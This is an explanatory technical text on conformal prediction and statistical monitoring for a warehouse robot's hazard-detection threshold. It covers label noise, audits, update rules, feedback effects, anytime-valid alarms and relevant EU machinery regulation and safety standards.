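The paper doesn't explain where the "true" labels behind its reported coverage of 90.73% came from, and the only label source it names for these trials is the detector, Grounding-DINO. If Grounding-DINO supplied them, the figure would measure how often the prediction sets contained the detector's label, not the real one. The online update pushes that rate towards 90% however poor the detector is.

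### What CoSMO assumes about its expert

The formal guarantee holds only if the expert is always right and the robot detects every obstacle, sees every cell within reach and keeps the distances specified in its map.

CoSMO queries the expert at every step, which can be expensive. Wang and colleagues propose that future versions query the expert only when the robot is very uncertain or its list of labels is inadequate. That would save money, but the robot would get no feedback on what it confidently misses. The same problem arises when a robot asks people for help only when it is unsure.

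Another weakness is that CoSMO adds no semantic clearance when the prediction set is empty, which happens when no known label is close enough to a cell's embedding. The robot then relies on ordinary collision avoidance. In the warehouse, a technician on an unusual folding platform might match neither "ladder in use" nor "stored ladder", and the robot could pass within centimetres of him.

Keeping the largest clearance around anything unrecognised would be safer, and Wang and colleagues explain that this extends the guarantee to cells with empty prediction sets. They tried fallback margins of 20 and 50 centimetres but found no clear benefit, with collision rates between 9.4% and 12.1% across all settings. But at most two collisions in each setting happened before the expert had named the hazard, and the robot had only five kinds of hazard to learn. The larger margin doesn't help with an unknown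 hazard that resembles a harmless known object, because the hazard's prediction set isn't empty.

CoSMO's guarantee also averages over all steps. To control the miss rate instead, the operator should move the threshold only for cases that the larger model labels as hazards. Any errors in those labels then affect the threshold directly.

### Random labelling errors

Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, study the simplest kind of labelling error. With a fixed probability, called the noise rate, a label drawn at random from all the possible ones replaces the correct label. In the long run, coverage then exceeds its target by

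noise/(1 − noise) × (1 − alpha − average set size/number of labels).

A random label usually falls outside a small prediction set, so the update counts an error and raises the threshold. If the sets already contain nearly all the labels, a random label usually falls inside and the update lowers the threshold, but this happens only when the model is very poor.

The formula agrees well with the experiments. On a dataset of 100 labels, with a 5% noise rate and a 90% coverage target, the average set contained 11.93 labels. The formula predicted a gap of 4.1 percentage points, and the measured gap was 3.9.

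*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) was, as far as its researchers knew, the first analysis of conformal prediction with wrong labels. Xi and colleagues credit this line of work with proving that uniform noise makes online methods too cautious, but the proof needs a strong assumption about the scores. Their own analysis drops the assumption and gives the size of the error.

Xi and colleagues also correct the update. For each case, they average the step over all possible labels, multiply that average by the noise rate, subtract the result from the step for the label received, and divide by one minus the noise rate. On average, this gives the same step as the correct label would. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, with 15% noise and a 90% coverage target, the correction reduced the coverage gap from 8.4 points to 0.2 and the average prediction set from 171 labels to 13.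 It requires uniform noise at a known rate, although they also tested it with an estimated rate.

In the warehouse, even a little random noise matters because real hazards are rare. Suppose the larger model gets one judgement in 1,000 wrong at random. Each day it then labels about 10 of the 9,900 harmless cases as hazards, in addition to the 100 real ones. The update tolerates errors on 5% of these 110 cases, or 5.5 a day. It also counts an inactive constraint as an error when the hazard is false, so the threshold rises until constraints are active for at least 4.5 of the 10 false hazards.

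Those 10 are a random sample of all harmless judgements. The robot must therefore activate constraints in at least 45% of harmless cases, or about 4,500 spurious constraints a day. It will miss almost no real hazards, but it will deliver few cartons. A person could remove most of the false hazards by checking only the reported misses, of which there would be about 15 a day at the intended miss rate.

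### Errors that the labeller shares with the robot

The larger model can also err in the other direction by overlooking a real hazard, which removes that case from the update. The odds formula for skipped cases applies here, where r is the chance that the larger model recognises a hazard the robot missed and s is the chance that it recognises one the robot caught.

If the labeller's errors are independent of the robot's, r equals s and the bias disappears. A labeller that recognises 83% of the hazards the robot caught and 83% of those it missed still keeps the miss rate at 5%.

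Suppose a second labeller recognises 95% of the hazards that the robot catches but only 25% of those it misses. The true odds of a miss are then 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 times the target odds, and the miss rate settles at 16.7%. At that rate, the second labeller also recognises 83% of all hazards. The two labellers therefore have the same overall accuracy, but the first leads to five misses a day and the second to about 17.

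Two models with similar training data are likely to make the same errors when they use the same image. In Ravichandran and colleagues' test on 100 images, the best VLM got about 85 right and a smaller version of the same model got about 67 right. If all 15 of the larger model's errors were among the smaller one's 33, the larger model would correct 18 of those 33, or 55%, and would agree with everything the smaller one got right. Using these shares as r and s gives a miss rate of 8.8%. If the two models' errors were independent, the miss rate would stay at 5%. Which case applies can't be determined from their accuracies alone.

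In the extreme case, the robot labels its own judgements by taking its VLM's more likely label as the truth. The half-hidden ladder is then labelled as stored, so the update leaves out that hazard. Every case labelled as a hazard has a hazard probability above 0.50 and so a score below 0.50. The threshold then falls from 0.80 to somewhere below 0.50, and the robot misses every hazard to which its VLM gives a probability below 0.50.

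More machine labels don't reduce this bias. The operator needs an estimate of r, which requires labels from people or another source that doesn't share the models' errors. A random audit can supply them.

### A later and closer view

The robot's own camera often gets a better view a moment after the decision. In the earlier example, the score for "in use" was 0.90 at the braking point but only 0.40 half a metre from the ladder. The robot can use the close view to label the distant one:

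1. Store the score and the state of the constraint at the braking point.
2. Track the ladder through the following frames.
3. If a closer frame shows clearly that somebody is on the ladder, use the stored state to record a miss or a catch, as with human corrections.

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot takes about a second to get from 1.75 metres to 0.3 metres, so the technician has little time to climb up or down. The label arrives too late to prevent that close pass, but the update can use it before the robot reaches the next ladder.

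This works well for errors caused by distance, poor focus or a rack that briefly blocks the view. It doesn't help if the VLM can't recognise a folding platform even up close. Suppose the close view reveals 60% of misses and confirms 90% of catches. The odds of a miss are then 1.5 times the target odds, and the miss rate settles at 7.3%.

The robot's caution can bias the labels the other way. After a miss, the robot drives right past the ladder and sees it from very close. After a catch, it stays at least a metre away or takes another route, so it may never confirm that the hazard was real. If that makes r higher than s, the robot becomes more cautious than the target requires.

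### A second sensor

A different kind of sensor is less likely to share the VLM's errors, but the laser scanner is little help in telling an occupied ladder from a stored one. A heat sensor could detect a person on the ladder in poor light, and a ceiling camera could show a person behind a rack. A radio badge would work without a clear view, but only for people who wear one.

Machine-made labels are more reliable when the sensors don't fail together. Darkness affects an ordinary camera but not a heat sensor, while a solid rack can block both if they are mounted on the robot. A ceiling camera avoids that problem, but running its images through the same VLM would repeat the model's systematic errors.

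Three sensors can reveal their own error rates without any labels if their errors are independent. Suppose the robot's camera, a ceiling camera and a heat sensor each judge whether ladders are in use, and each is equally likely to be wrong about ladders in use and stored ones. If two sensors have error rates e1 and e2, the share of ladders on which they disagree is

(1 − (1 − 2 × e1) × (1 − 2 × e2))/2.

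Suppose the two cameras disagree on 14% of ladders, the robot's camera and the heat sensor on 26%, and the ceiling camera and the heat sensor on 23%. Solving the three equations gives error rates of 10% for the robot's camera, 5% for the ceiling camera and 20% for the heat sensor.

If the cameras share their errors, the calculation gives the wrong error rates. Suppose both are wrong about the same 10% of ladders, and the heat sensor is still wrong about 20%. The cameras never disagree with each other, and each disagrees with the heat sensor on 26% of ladders. The equations then give both cameras an error rate of 0% and the heat sensor one of 26%. An operator who trusted these figures would replace the heat sensor, which is the only sensor that could reveal the cameras' errors.

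Real sensors also have different error rates for ladders in use and stored ladders. The eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no answers give seven independent proportions, just enough to estimate six error rates and the share of ladders in use. The same proportions therefore can't also be used to test whether the errors are independent.

### Error signals from the control loop

A robot can also check its predictions against what happens next. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this with a method called Adaptive Conformal Filtering. It uses a neural network that estimates a safety value, which is positive if a backup controller should still be able to avoid failure and negative if it probably can't. At each step, the filter does the following:

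1. It predicts the safety value that would result from the planner's command and subtracts a margin for error.
2. If the result is too low, the backup controller takes over.
3. After the robot has moved, the filter recomputes the safety value from the new camera image.
4. If the prediction was too high by more than the margin, the filter counts an error. Adaptive Conformal Inference then adjusts the margin.

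This gives an error signal at every step without a person or a second model, but the same network produces both the prediction and the value that checks it. The method guarantees that, in the long run, the planner's commands lead to a learned safety value below the chosen limit in at most a fraction alpha of steps. This guarantee doesn't cover the true level of safety, and Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee.

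Suppose the safety value in the warehouse is the robot's distance from the ladder's one-metre zone. The filter predicts a value of 1.2 metres, but the next image shows a technician on the ladder and the value drops to 0.4. The prediction was 0.8 metres too high, which is evidence that the network recognised a hazard late. If the network never recognises the technician, the predicted value and the value computed from the next image may both be 1.2 metres. The filter then records a success and may reduce its margin, even if the robot is already inside the zone.

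Huriot and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one environment, a car had to reach goals while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles, and they ran each method 25 times for 1,000 steps per run.

| Method | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed limit | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive filter, alpha = 50% | 54.1 | 0.96 |
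| Adaptive filter, alpha = 10% | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter clearly did better by this measure, but a step counted as unsafe when the learned safety value was negative, so the test results also came from the network. Huriot and colleagues suggest assuming that errors in the learned value correlate with changes in real safety. That is plausible when a disturbance affects the car's speed or steering, which they tested in another simulation, but much less plausible when the network doesn't recognise an object as a hazard.

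### Adjusting the threshold from unlabelled images

Image classifiers tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, so a drop in confidence can be a sign that the old threshold is too low. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, measure uncertainty with entropy:

−(sum over all labels of p × ln p),

where p is the probability of each label. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely.

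The first method, ECP, computes the entropy of every new image and takes a high quantile of these values, such as the 90th percentile for a 90% coverage target. If this quantile is above 1, ECP multiplies the probabilities by it before applying the old threshold. For example, if the quantile is 2 and the threshold is 0.80, a label needs a probability of only 0.10 instead of 0.20, as if the threshold were 0.90. A stronger version multiplies by the square of the quantile. The second method, EACP, also retrains the model on the new images to make its predictions more certain.

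The table shows the stronger versions with a 90% target.

| New images | Coverage without adjustment | Coverage with ECP | Coverage with EACP | Average set size, unadjusted / EACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 81% | 91% | 91% | 2.5 / 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R (artwork and other renditions) | 50% | 72% | 80% | 3.4 / 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 3% | 27% | 30% | 3.4 / 10.1 |
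| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 84% | 88% | 89% | 3.9 / 5.6 |

Kasa and colleagues also tested images whose quality gradually got worse. EACP's sets included the true label 88% of the time and averaged 22 labels. A version of Adaptive Conformal Inference that received every true label reached 90% coverage, but its sets averaged 101 labels. In the worst run of 128 images, EACP's coverage was 20 percentage points off target, compared with seven for Adaptive Conformal Inference. Neither ECP nor EACP has a statistical guarantee.

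ECP would have no effect on the warehouse robot's choice between "in use" and "stored". With two labels, entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and ECP changes nothing when entropy is below 1. The operator would have to rescale ECP and then test the new rule on labelled hazards.

*Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) instead compares the model's confidence on old and new images. Suppose the target miss rate is 5%, and the VLM's top probability is below 0.60 for 5% of the new images but only 2% of the old ones. The method would recalibrate on the old labelled cases with a miss rate of 2% instead of 5%. With 100 cases, the threshold becomes the 99th smallest score instead of the 96th. A second estimate uses the most confident predictions, and the method takes the lower of the two miss rates.

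Without recalibration, one standard conformal method with a 90% target covered 38% of the true labels on sketches of ImageNet objects. Yilmaz and Heckel report that their method greatly reduced such gaps and nearly closed some. They prove that one of the two estimates works in a simple model with two features, but point out that no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data in general.

In the warehouse, 99% of judgements involve no hazard, so overall confidence mostly reflects harmless scenes. Even if every hazard became harder to recognise, only 1% of the images would change. The operator can't compare the hazard images separately, because picking them out would require labels.

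### Why a confidently wrong model defeats these methods

In each of two hypothetical warehouses, the robot passes 50 ladders a day and the VLM gives "stored" a probability of 0.98 every time. In the first, all 50 ladders are stored, but in the second, racks hide technicians on ten of them. Because the probabilities are identical, any method that relies only on them must choose the same threshold for both sites. With a threshold of 0.80, the robot makes no misses at these ladders in the first warehouse and ten in the second. If the second warehouse has 100 hazards a day, those ten misses raise the miss rate to at least twice the target.

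Low entropy doesn't show whether a model is right or confidently wrong. ImageNet-A comes close to the confidently wrong case, and even EACP covered only 30% of the true labels there. Retraining a model to be more certain can also reinforce its errors. If the VLM gives a half-hidden ladder 0.70 for "stored", the easiest way to reduce the entropy is to raise that probability. Yilmaz and Heckel saw a related failure with a network that was highly confident about nearly all images. The estimate based on the most confident predictions then had a cut-off close to 1.0 and did not improve coverage.

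Bounds based on optimal transport have the same problem. Optimal transport measures how far one set of scores has to move, on average, to match another. Suppose the scores of real hazards have moved by 0.01 on average since calibration, and the density of the old scores never exceeds 2. A standard inequality then limits the loss of coverage to √(2 × 2 × 0.01), or 20 percentage points. This bound is loose for such a small shift, and computing it requires the scores of the true labels. For each of the 50 ladders, the operator knows that "in use" scores 0.98 and "stored" scores 0.02, but not which label is true. Without further assumptions, the number of misses could be anything from 0 to 50.

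## Combining the evidence, changing the threshold and checking the result

After a month, the warehouse operator has two conflicting estimates of the robot's miss rate. The robot encountered about 3,000 real hazards, and staff reported ten confirmed misses. Based on the test with planted hazards, staff report an estimated 20% of misses, so their reports imply 50 misses (1.7%). The random audits imply 150 misses (5.0%). The robot is exactly on its 5% target according to the audits, but more cautious than it needs to be according to the reports.

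### Where the extra 100 misses come from

The audits followed the split plan, with half of the reviews at the loading bays and aisle crossings.

| | Bays and crossings | Other aisles | Whole warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Audited hazards | 540 | 3 | 543 |
| Misses found | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Weight of each | 5 | 95 | |
| Estimated misses | 55 | 95 | 150 |
| Estimated miss rate | 2.0% | 32% | 5.0% |
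| 95% interval | 1.1% to 3.5% | 1% to 91% | 1% to 13% |

At the bays and crossings, the two records give similar estimates, with 50 misses from the reports and 55 from the audits. If two of the ten reported misses also appeared in the audits, as expected at a 20% sampling rate, capture-recapture also gives 10 × 11 / 2 = 55.

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the other aisles. Dividing the reports by 20% is valid only if staff notice one miss in five everywhere, but hardly anyone is in those aisles. If nobody reports anything there, the figure of 50 covers only the bays and crossings.

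The audits cover the other aisles, but a single recording accounts for 95 of their estimated 150 misses. If the random draw had skipped it, the estimate would have been 55. Even if the true miss rate in those aisles were 5%, or 15 misses a month, the audits would find none of them in 85% of months.

The usual standard error for the total is about 96 misses, which would give a 95% interval that starts below zero, so it is better to compute an exact interval for each zone and add them. To be at least 95% sure of the total, the operator needs a 97.5% interval for each zone. These are 28 to 100 misses at the bays and crossings and 2 to 280 elsewhere, which gives a total between 30 and 380.

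### Why the threshold should stay where it is

The warehouse uses one threshold everywhere. Lowering it, which the reports alone seem to justify, would also add misses in the aisles where the robot may already be missing a third of the hazards. Raising it based on one recording from somewhere else would add spurious constraints at the bays and crossings, where the miss rate is well below 5%.

The operator should keep the threshold at 0.80 and gather more evidence about the other aisles. Moving reviews there from the bays and crossings would not be enough, since even 180 of the 200 daily reviews would find only about six hazards a month. The operator could instead label a random sample of 30,000 judgements from the month's existing recordings of those aisles. The sample should contain about 32 real hazards, and one person could label it in 83 hours, or roughly two weeks.

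Five or more misses among the 32 would be a good reason to act. That would happen only 2% of the time if the true miss rate were 5%, but 99% of the time if it were 32%. At a true rate of 15%, it would happen about half the time, so a count just below five would be a reason to collect more labels.

Two weeks is a long time if the robot is missing a third of the hazards. An operator who can't accept that risk can meanwhile switch on every constraint in those aisles. The robot still logs the scores, so reviewers can work out which hazards a threshold of 0.80 would have missed.

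### An update rule with unequal steps

For later months, the operator needs a rule that doesn't require a fresh argument each time:

1. Raise the threshold by 0.001 after every confirmed miss, whatever the source.
2. Lower it only at a monthly review, and only if random audits support the lower value.
3. Never lower it below 0.70.
4. Test every change on recorded data before the robot uses it.

The steps are unequal because people notice spurious constraints far more often than misses, so a mistaken increase is much easier to discover and undo than a mistaken reduction. The month above produced 20 different confirmed misses, counting only once each of the two that appeared in both records. The rule would therefore have moved the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, which is close enough to leaving it unchanged. Misses caused by worn brakes or undetected objects don't count, for the reasons given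 in the discussion of near-miss logs.

Reductions need stronger evidence than overrides or a month with few reports. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* has a suitable test, which starts at the most cautious setting and moves down only as labels justify it. For each candidate threshold, an imaginary gambler with a capital of 1 bets that the miss rate is below 5%. Each audited hazard multiplies the capital by

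1 + stake × (0.05 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the candidate threshold would have missed the hazard and 0 otherwise. With a stake of 0.5, a catch multiplies the capital by 1.025 and a miss by 0.525, so one miss wipes out the gains from about 26 catches. If the true rate is 5% or more, the gambler can't expect to make money. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can check after every hazard and stop as soon as it does.

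With the largest possible stake, 1/0.95, the capital reaches 20 after 59 catches in a row, the same number as in the fixed audit described earlier, but a single miss reduces it to zero. The smaller stake allows some misses without losing all the capital. After the 540 audited hazards at the bays and crossings, 11 of which were missed, the capital is about 390.

The operator can use the stored scores to repeat the calculation for lower thresholds. With 540 audited hazards, a candidate threshold passes if no more than 15 hazards score above it, and the operator may adopt it only if every higher candidate has also passed. Testing many candidates needs no extra correction, because lowering the threshold can only add misses. The operator could choose an unsafe threshold only after a false pass at the boundary between safe and unsafe thresholds, and the 1-in-20 limit already covers that.

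The proof assumes that the source of hazards doesn't change. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control (2026)* extends this type of guarantee to shifts between calibration and deployment, but only if the operator knows how to weight the calibration cases to match those in deployment.

The floor protects against hazards too rare for the audits to measure, such as chemical spills, and against labelling mistakes. For the half-hidden ladder in the first example, the correct label, "in use", has a nonconformity score of 0.70, so with any threshold below 0.70 the robot would treat the ladder as stored. Only a new site calibration should change the floor.

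Testing a threshold change on recorded data means applying the new threshold to the stored scores and listing every judgement that changes. For a reduction, the list contains the hazards that would become misses and the spurious constraints that would disappear. Somebody should look at these cases even if the count passes the test, because four new misses at the same crossing need a different response from four scattered ones. The comparison also catches typing errors, such as 0.08 instead of 0.80. A computer can run the comparison in minutes, so even an urgent raise can wait for it.

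### Too much caution and the off switch

One objection to this rule is that it only adds caution. If the threshold rose by 0.02 a month and was never lowered, it would go from 0.80 to 1.00 in ten months, and the robot would then treat every ladder as occupied. Long before that, someone would turn the filter off, as factory workers have done with machine guards.

This is a serious problem even on safety grounds, because a robot with its filter off misses every hazard. Suppose extra caution cuts the miss rate from 5% to 2%, but staff switch off the filter for a share b of hazards. The overall miss rate is

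2% × (1 − b) + b,

which is back at 5% when b is only 3.1%. The operator should therefore log when the filter is off and count the hazards the robot meets in that time as misses.

The rule can correct itself at the bays and crossings. With a miss rate of 2%, the gambler's capital reaches 20 after an average of about 265 audited hazards, which takes about 15 days. The monthly review, which happens whether or not anyone has complained, can then reverse the month's increases.

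The objection is right for the other aisles, where three audited hazards a month will almost never justify a reduction. Those aisles also account for 95% of the robot's judgements, so unnecessary stops there cause a lot of disruption. The solution is to collect more labels, as in the two-week review, or to improve the robot's view so that real hazards get lower scores. A rising number of overrides is a good sign that it is time to do one or the other.

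### Old evidence about a changed robot

Every change of threshold also changes the data. When the operator raises the threshold, the robot keeps away from more ladders, so its camera records technicians from farther away, and it detours through aisles it used to avoid. Staff who no longer have to step aside may press the stop button less often, so the 20% reporting probability applies only to the robot's earlier behavior. The operator still knows each case's chance of being audited, but last month's audited miss rate comes from routes the robot may no longer take.

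*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop using a simulated car and pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays outside a safety radius around it. Conformal prediction determines the radius from earlier prediction errors. With a large radius, the car stays so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacts, and the predictions are accurate. Recalibrating on those runs gives a much smaller radius. The car then comes close, the pedestrian moves aside and the predictions fail. With a coverage target of 90% and 1,000 runs per round, coverage under plain recalibration fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled.

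Their solution adds an allowance for the effect of the change itself. Let r be the current setting, and q the setting that data collected under r seem to require. A number kappa, below 1, limits how far the required setting can move when the actual one moves by one unit. The next setting is

(q + kappa × r)/(1 + kappa) if q is at or below r,

(q − kappa × r)/(1 − kappa) if q is above r.

With a threshold of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.5, the formula gives 0.73 if the data suggest 0.70, and 0.90 if they suggest 0.85. The formula therefore moves only part of the way to the suggested value when that value is less cautious, but overshoots it when it is more cautious. In the pedestrian simulation, adjusting the threshold this way kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank.

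A second simulation, with a drone flying among five others, shows that the loop isn't always dangerous. The safety radius shrank from 8 metres to 3.82 in one round and to about 1 metre after five, but plain recalibration avoided every collision too. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones' training, which taught them to expect neighbours that avoid collisions, so changing the radius had little effect on them.

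The warehouse operator can use the formula, but its guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee requires the robot's behaviour to change smoothly with the threshold, whereas a constraint is either on or off, so a tiny change in the threshold can send the robot down another aisle. The value of kappa for a warehouse is also unknown. The operator should therefore lower the threshold in small steps and collect new audits after each one.

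More caution can also make a robot less safe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a control barrier function, the kind of filter that CORE uses. The filter's margin for errors in its model of the motion comes from runs of the original controller, which is always safe. But the model reverses the effect of the controls, so inputs that the filter calculates will move the system away from the safety boundary actually move it across. Under the example's conditions, the new controller, which uses the filter with this margin, is unsafe in practically every run.

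The example is deliberately extreme, but something similar could happen in the warehouse. If a higher threshold closes the wide aisle, the robot may detour through a narrow one where racks hide the technicians. The operator can't detect this from stored scores, because the robot hadn't taken the detour when they were recorded. After raising the threshold, the operator should check where the robot now drives as well as how often it stops.

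*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses old evidence in another way. It reweights the records of a policy known to be safe according to how much more often a new policy would take each action. A cap on this ratio limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one. The method begins with the safest cap and loosens it as long as the estimated risk stays within the allowed limit. The paper tests the method on tasks such as answering medical questions and designing molecules. The method assumes that the environment stays the same, so it doesn't cover technicians who change their habits. The old policy must also have sometimes taken the actions that the new one will take. At a threshold of 0.80, the robot never ignored a ladder with a score of 0.78, so its records contain no examples of how people react when it does.

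Statisticians call a prediction "performative" if using it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Risk Control (2025)* looks for the least cautious threshold that still meets a risk limit under this effect. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium (2026)* gives a coverage guarantee for the point at which retraining no longer changes anything, and the guarantee weakens with distance from that point. A technician also needs protection in the months before the warehouse reaches that point. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* makes the same distinction, noting that one earlier iterative method is proven to converge but not to provide coverage after each update.

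### Checks that stay valid however often anyone looks

After a change, the operator will want to look at the results every day. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid for this, because each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. The monthly check of 20 new hazards, which triggers an investigation at four misses, gives a false alarm in 1.6% of months. But the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% over a year and 62% over five years.

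A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each new label, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. *RiLACS (2021)* uses confidence sequences to audit elections. Officials draw ballots and can certify the result as soon as the interval rules out any other winner. They can also keep drawing after that for extra assurance, without increasing the risk of certifying a wrong result.

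Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply this to a model in use:

1. Compute an upper limit on the model's original error rate from a fixed set of labelled cases.
2. After each new label, compute a lower limit on its current error rate from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

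The chance of ever giving a false alarm then stays below a level set in advance. The new cases must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing. If it does, the test tracks the average error rate since deployment. The alarm can also use a fixed limit, such as the warehouse's 5%.

The test does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits. Only shifting the digits set off the alarm consistently, though this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In another, they added fog to photographs and monitored prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage enough to set off the alarm.

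The imaginary gambler can do this job too, by betting that the miss rate is above 5%. With a stake of 1, each miss multiplies the capital by 1.95 and each catch multiplies it by 0.95. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20. If the miss rate at the bays and crossings jumps to 10%, the alarm takes about 145 audited hazards to sound, or eight days. If it jumps to 25%, the alarm takes about 23, or less than a day and a half. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences (2023)* proves that its own method also has a shorter expected delay when the change is more harmful.

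Those figures assume that the gambler starts betting when the miss rate rises. After a month of 540 hazards at a 2% miss rate, the capital would be about one 450-millionth of a unit. If the miss rate then rose to 10%, the capital would take nearly two months just to get back to 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the standard remedy: start a new test at every case and raise the alarm when any of these tests does. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the operator can choose how rare they are on average.

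*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on p-values instead of the error rate. Each new labelled case gets a p-value, roughly the share of calibration cases with a higher nonconformity score. If nothing has changed, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to profit from betting on them. If they start to cluster, the winnings grow. The running record of winnings is called a test martingale. The *WATCH* version reweights the calibration cases to resemble the new inputs, so that a mild shift, such as a somewhat younger group of patients, doesn't cause an alarm.

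They compared it with the earlier test on three datasets after a harmful change in the relation between inputs and labels. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm, with the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%.

| Dataset | Prinster and colleagues | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

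At 18 audited hazards a day, the delays in the first row would be about six and 30 days. The advantage was much smaller when both methods used restarts, and it disappeared on the bicycle data. The original theorem needed a correction because early versions of the paper left out an assumption about how new cases may depend on the order of old ones. Prinster and colleagues now give a counterexample to that theorem and report that their experiments are unaffected.

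The faster alarm is less informative because it reacts to score changes in either direction. Better lighting that makes hazards easier to recognise could set it off. An alarm is a good reason to look at recordings, but the operator needs the miss rate to decide on the threshold.

Both methods need labels for real hazards, which in the warehouse come from random audits. The labels can arrive late as long as they don't arrive selectively. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts (2026)* builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner. Some monitors need no labels. Prinster and colleagues run a second monitor on the inputs alone to help find the cause of an alarm. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor doesn't, the images probably look the same as before but their meaning has changed. *Anytime-Valid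 Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates (2026)* checks a robot's observed motion against the function that is supposed to certify its safety.

| Monitor | Labels it needs | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | A random sample of real hazards | The robot misses too many hazards |
| Weighted p-values | The same, plus a calibration set | Scores no longer behave as they did, for better or worse |
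| Inputs only | None | The images look different |
| Barrier certificate | None | The robot's motion no longer fits the certificate |

The monitors without labels can't detect a technician whom the robot confidently mistakes for part of a stored ladder. The monitors also differ in how fast the robot should respond to their alarms. In the barrier certificate experiments, an alarm stops a robot arm and locks its brakes, which leaves the task unfinished. The evidence behind a miss rate alarm builds up over days, so an emergency stop would achieve little. Switching on every constraint in the affected zone protects people while somebody investigates. Whenever the threshold changes, the operator should restart the monitors, because their earlier labels came from the robot's old behaviour.

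### Changing a safety setting in service

The law may limit who can change the threshold and how far. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of a machine's safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. The machine must also be able to keep a record of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload.

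A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A change, even a purely digital one, counts as substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. The warehouse operator should therefore agree on the permitted range, such as 0.70 to 1.00, with the manufacturer before the robot starts work, so that adjustments within that range are part of the design. An automatic update without a lower limit would be much harder to defend.

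ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, applies to robot arms, including arms on mobile platforms. A robot that only carries cartons fits better under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products best known for self-driving cars, comes closest to the monitoring described here. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and for safety performance indicators that test the argument in service. Each indicator links a measurement and a limit to a claim in the argument, and if the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. The audited miss rate, with its 5% limit, would make a better indicator than the number of complaints.
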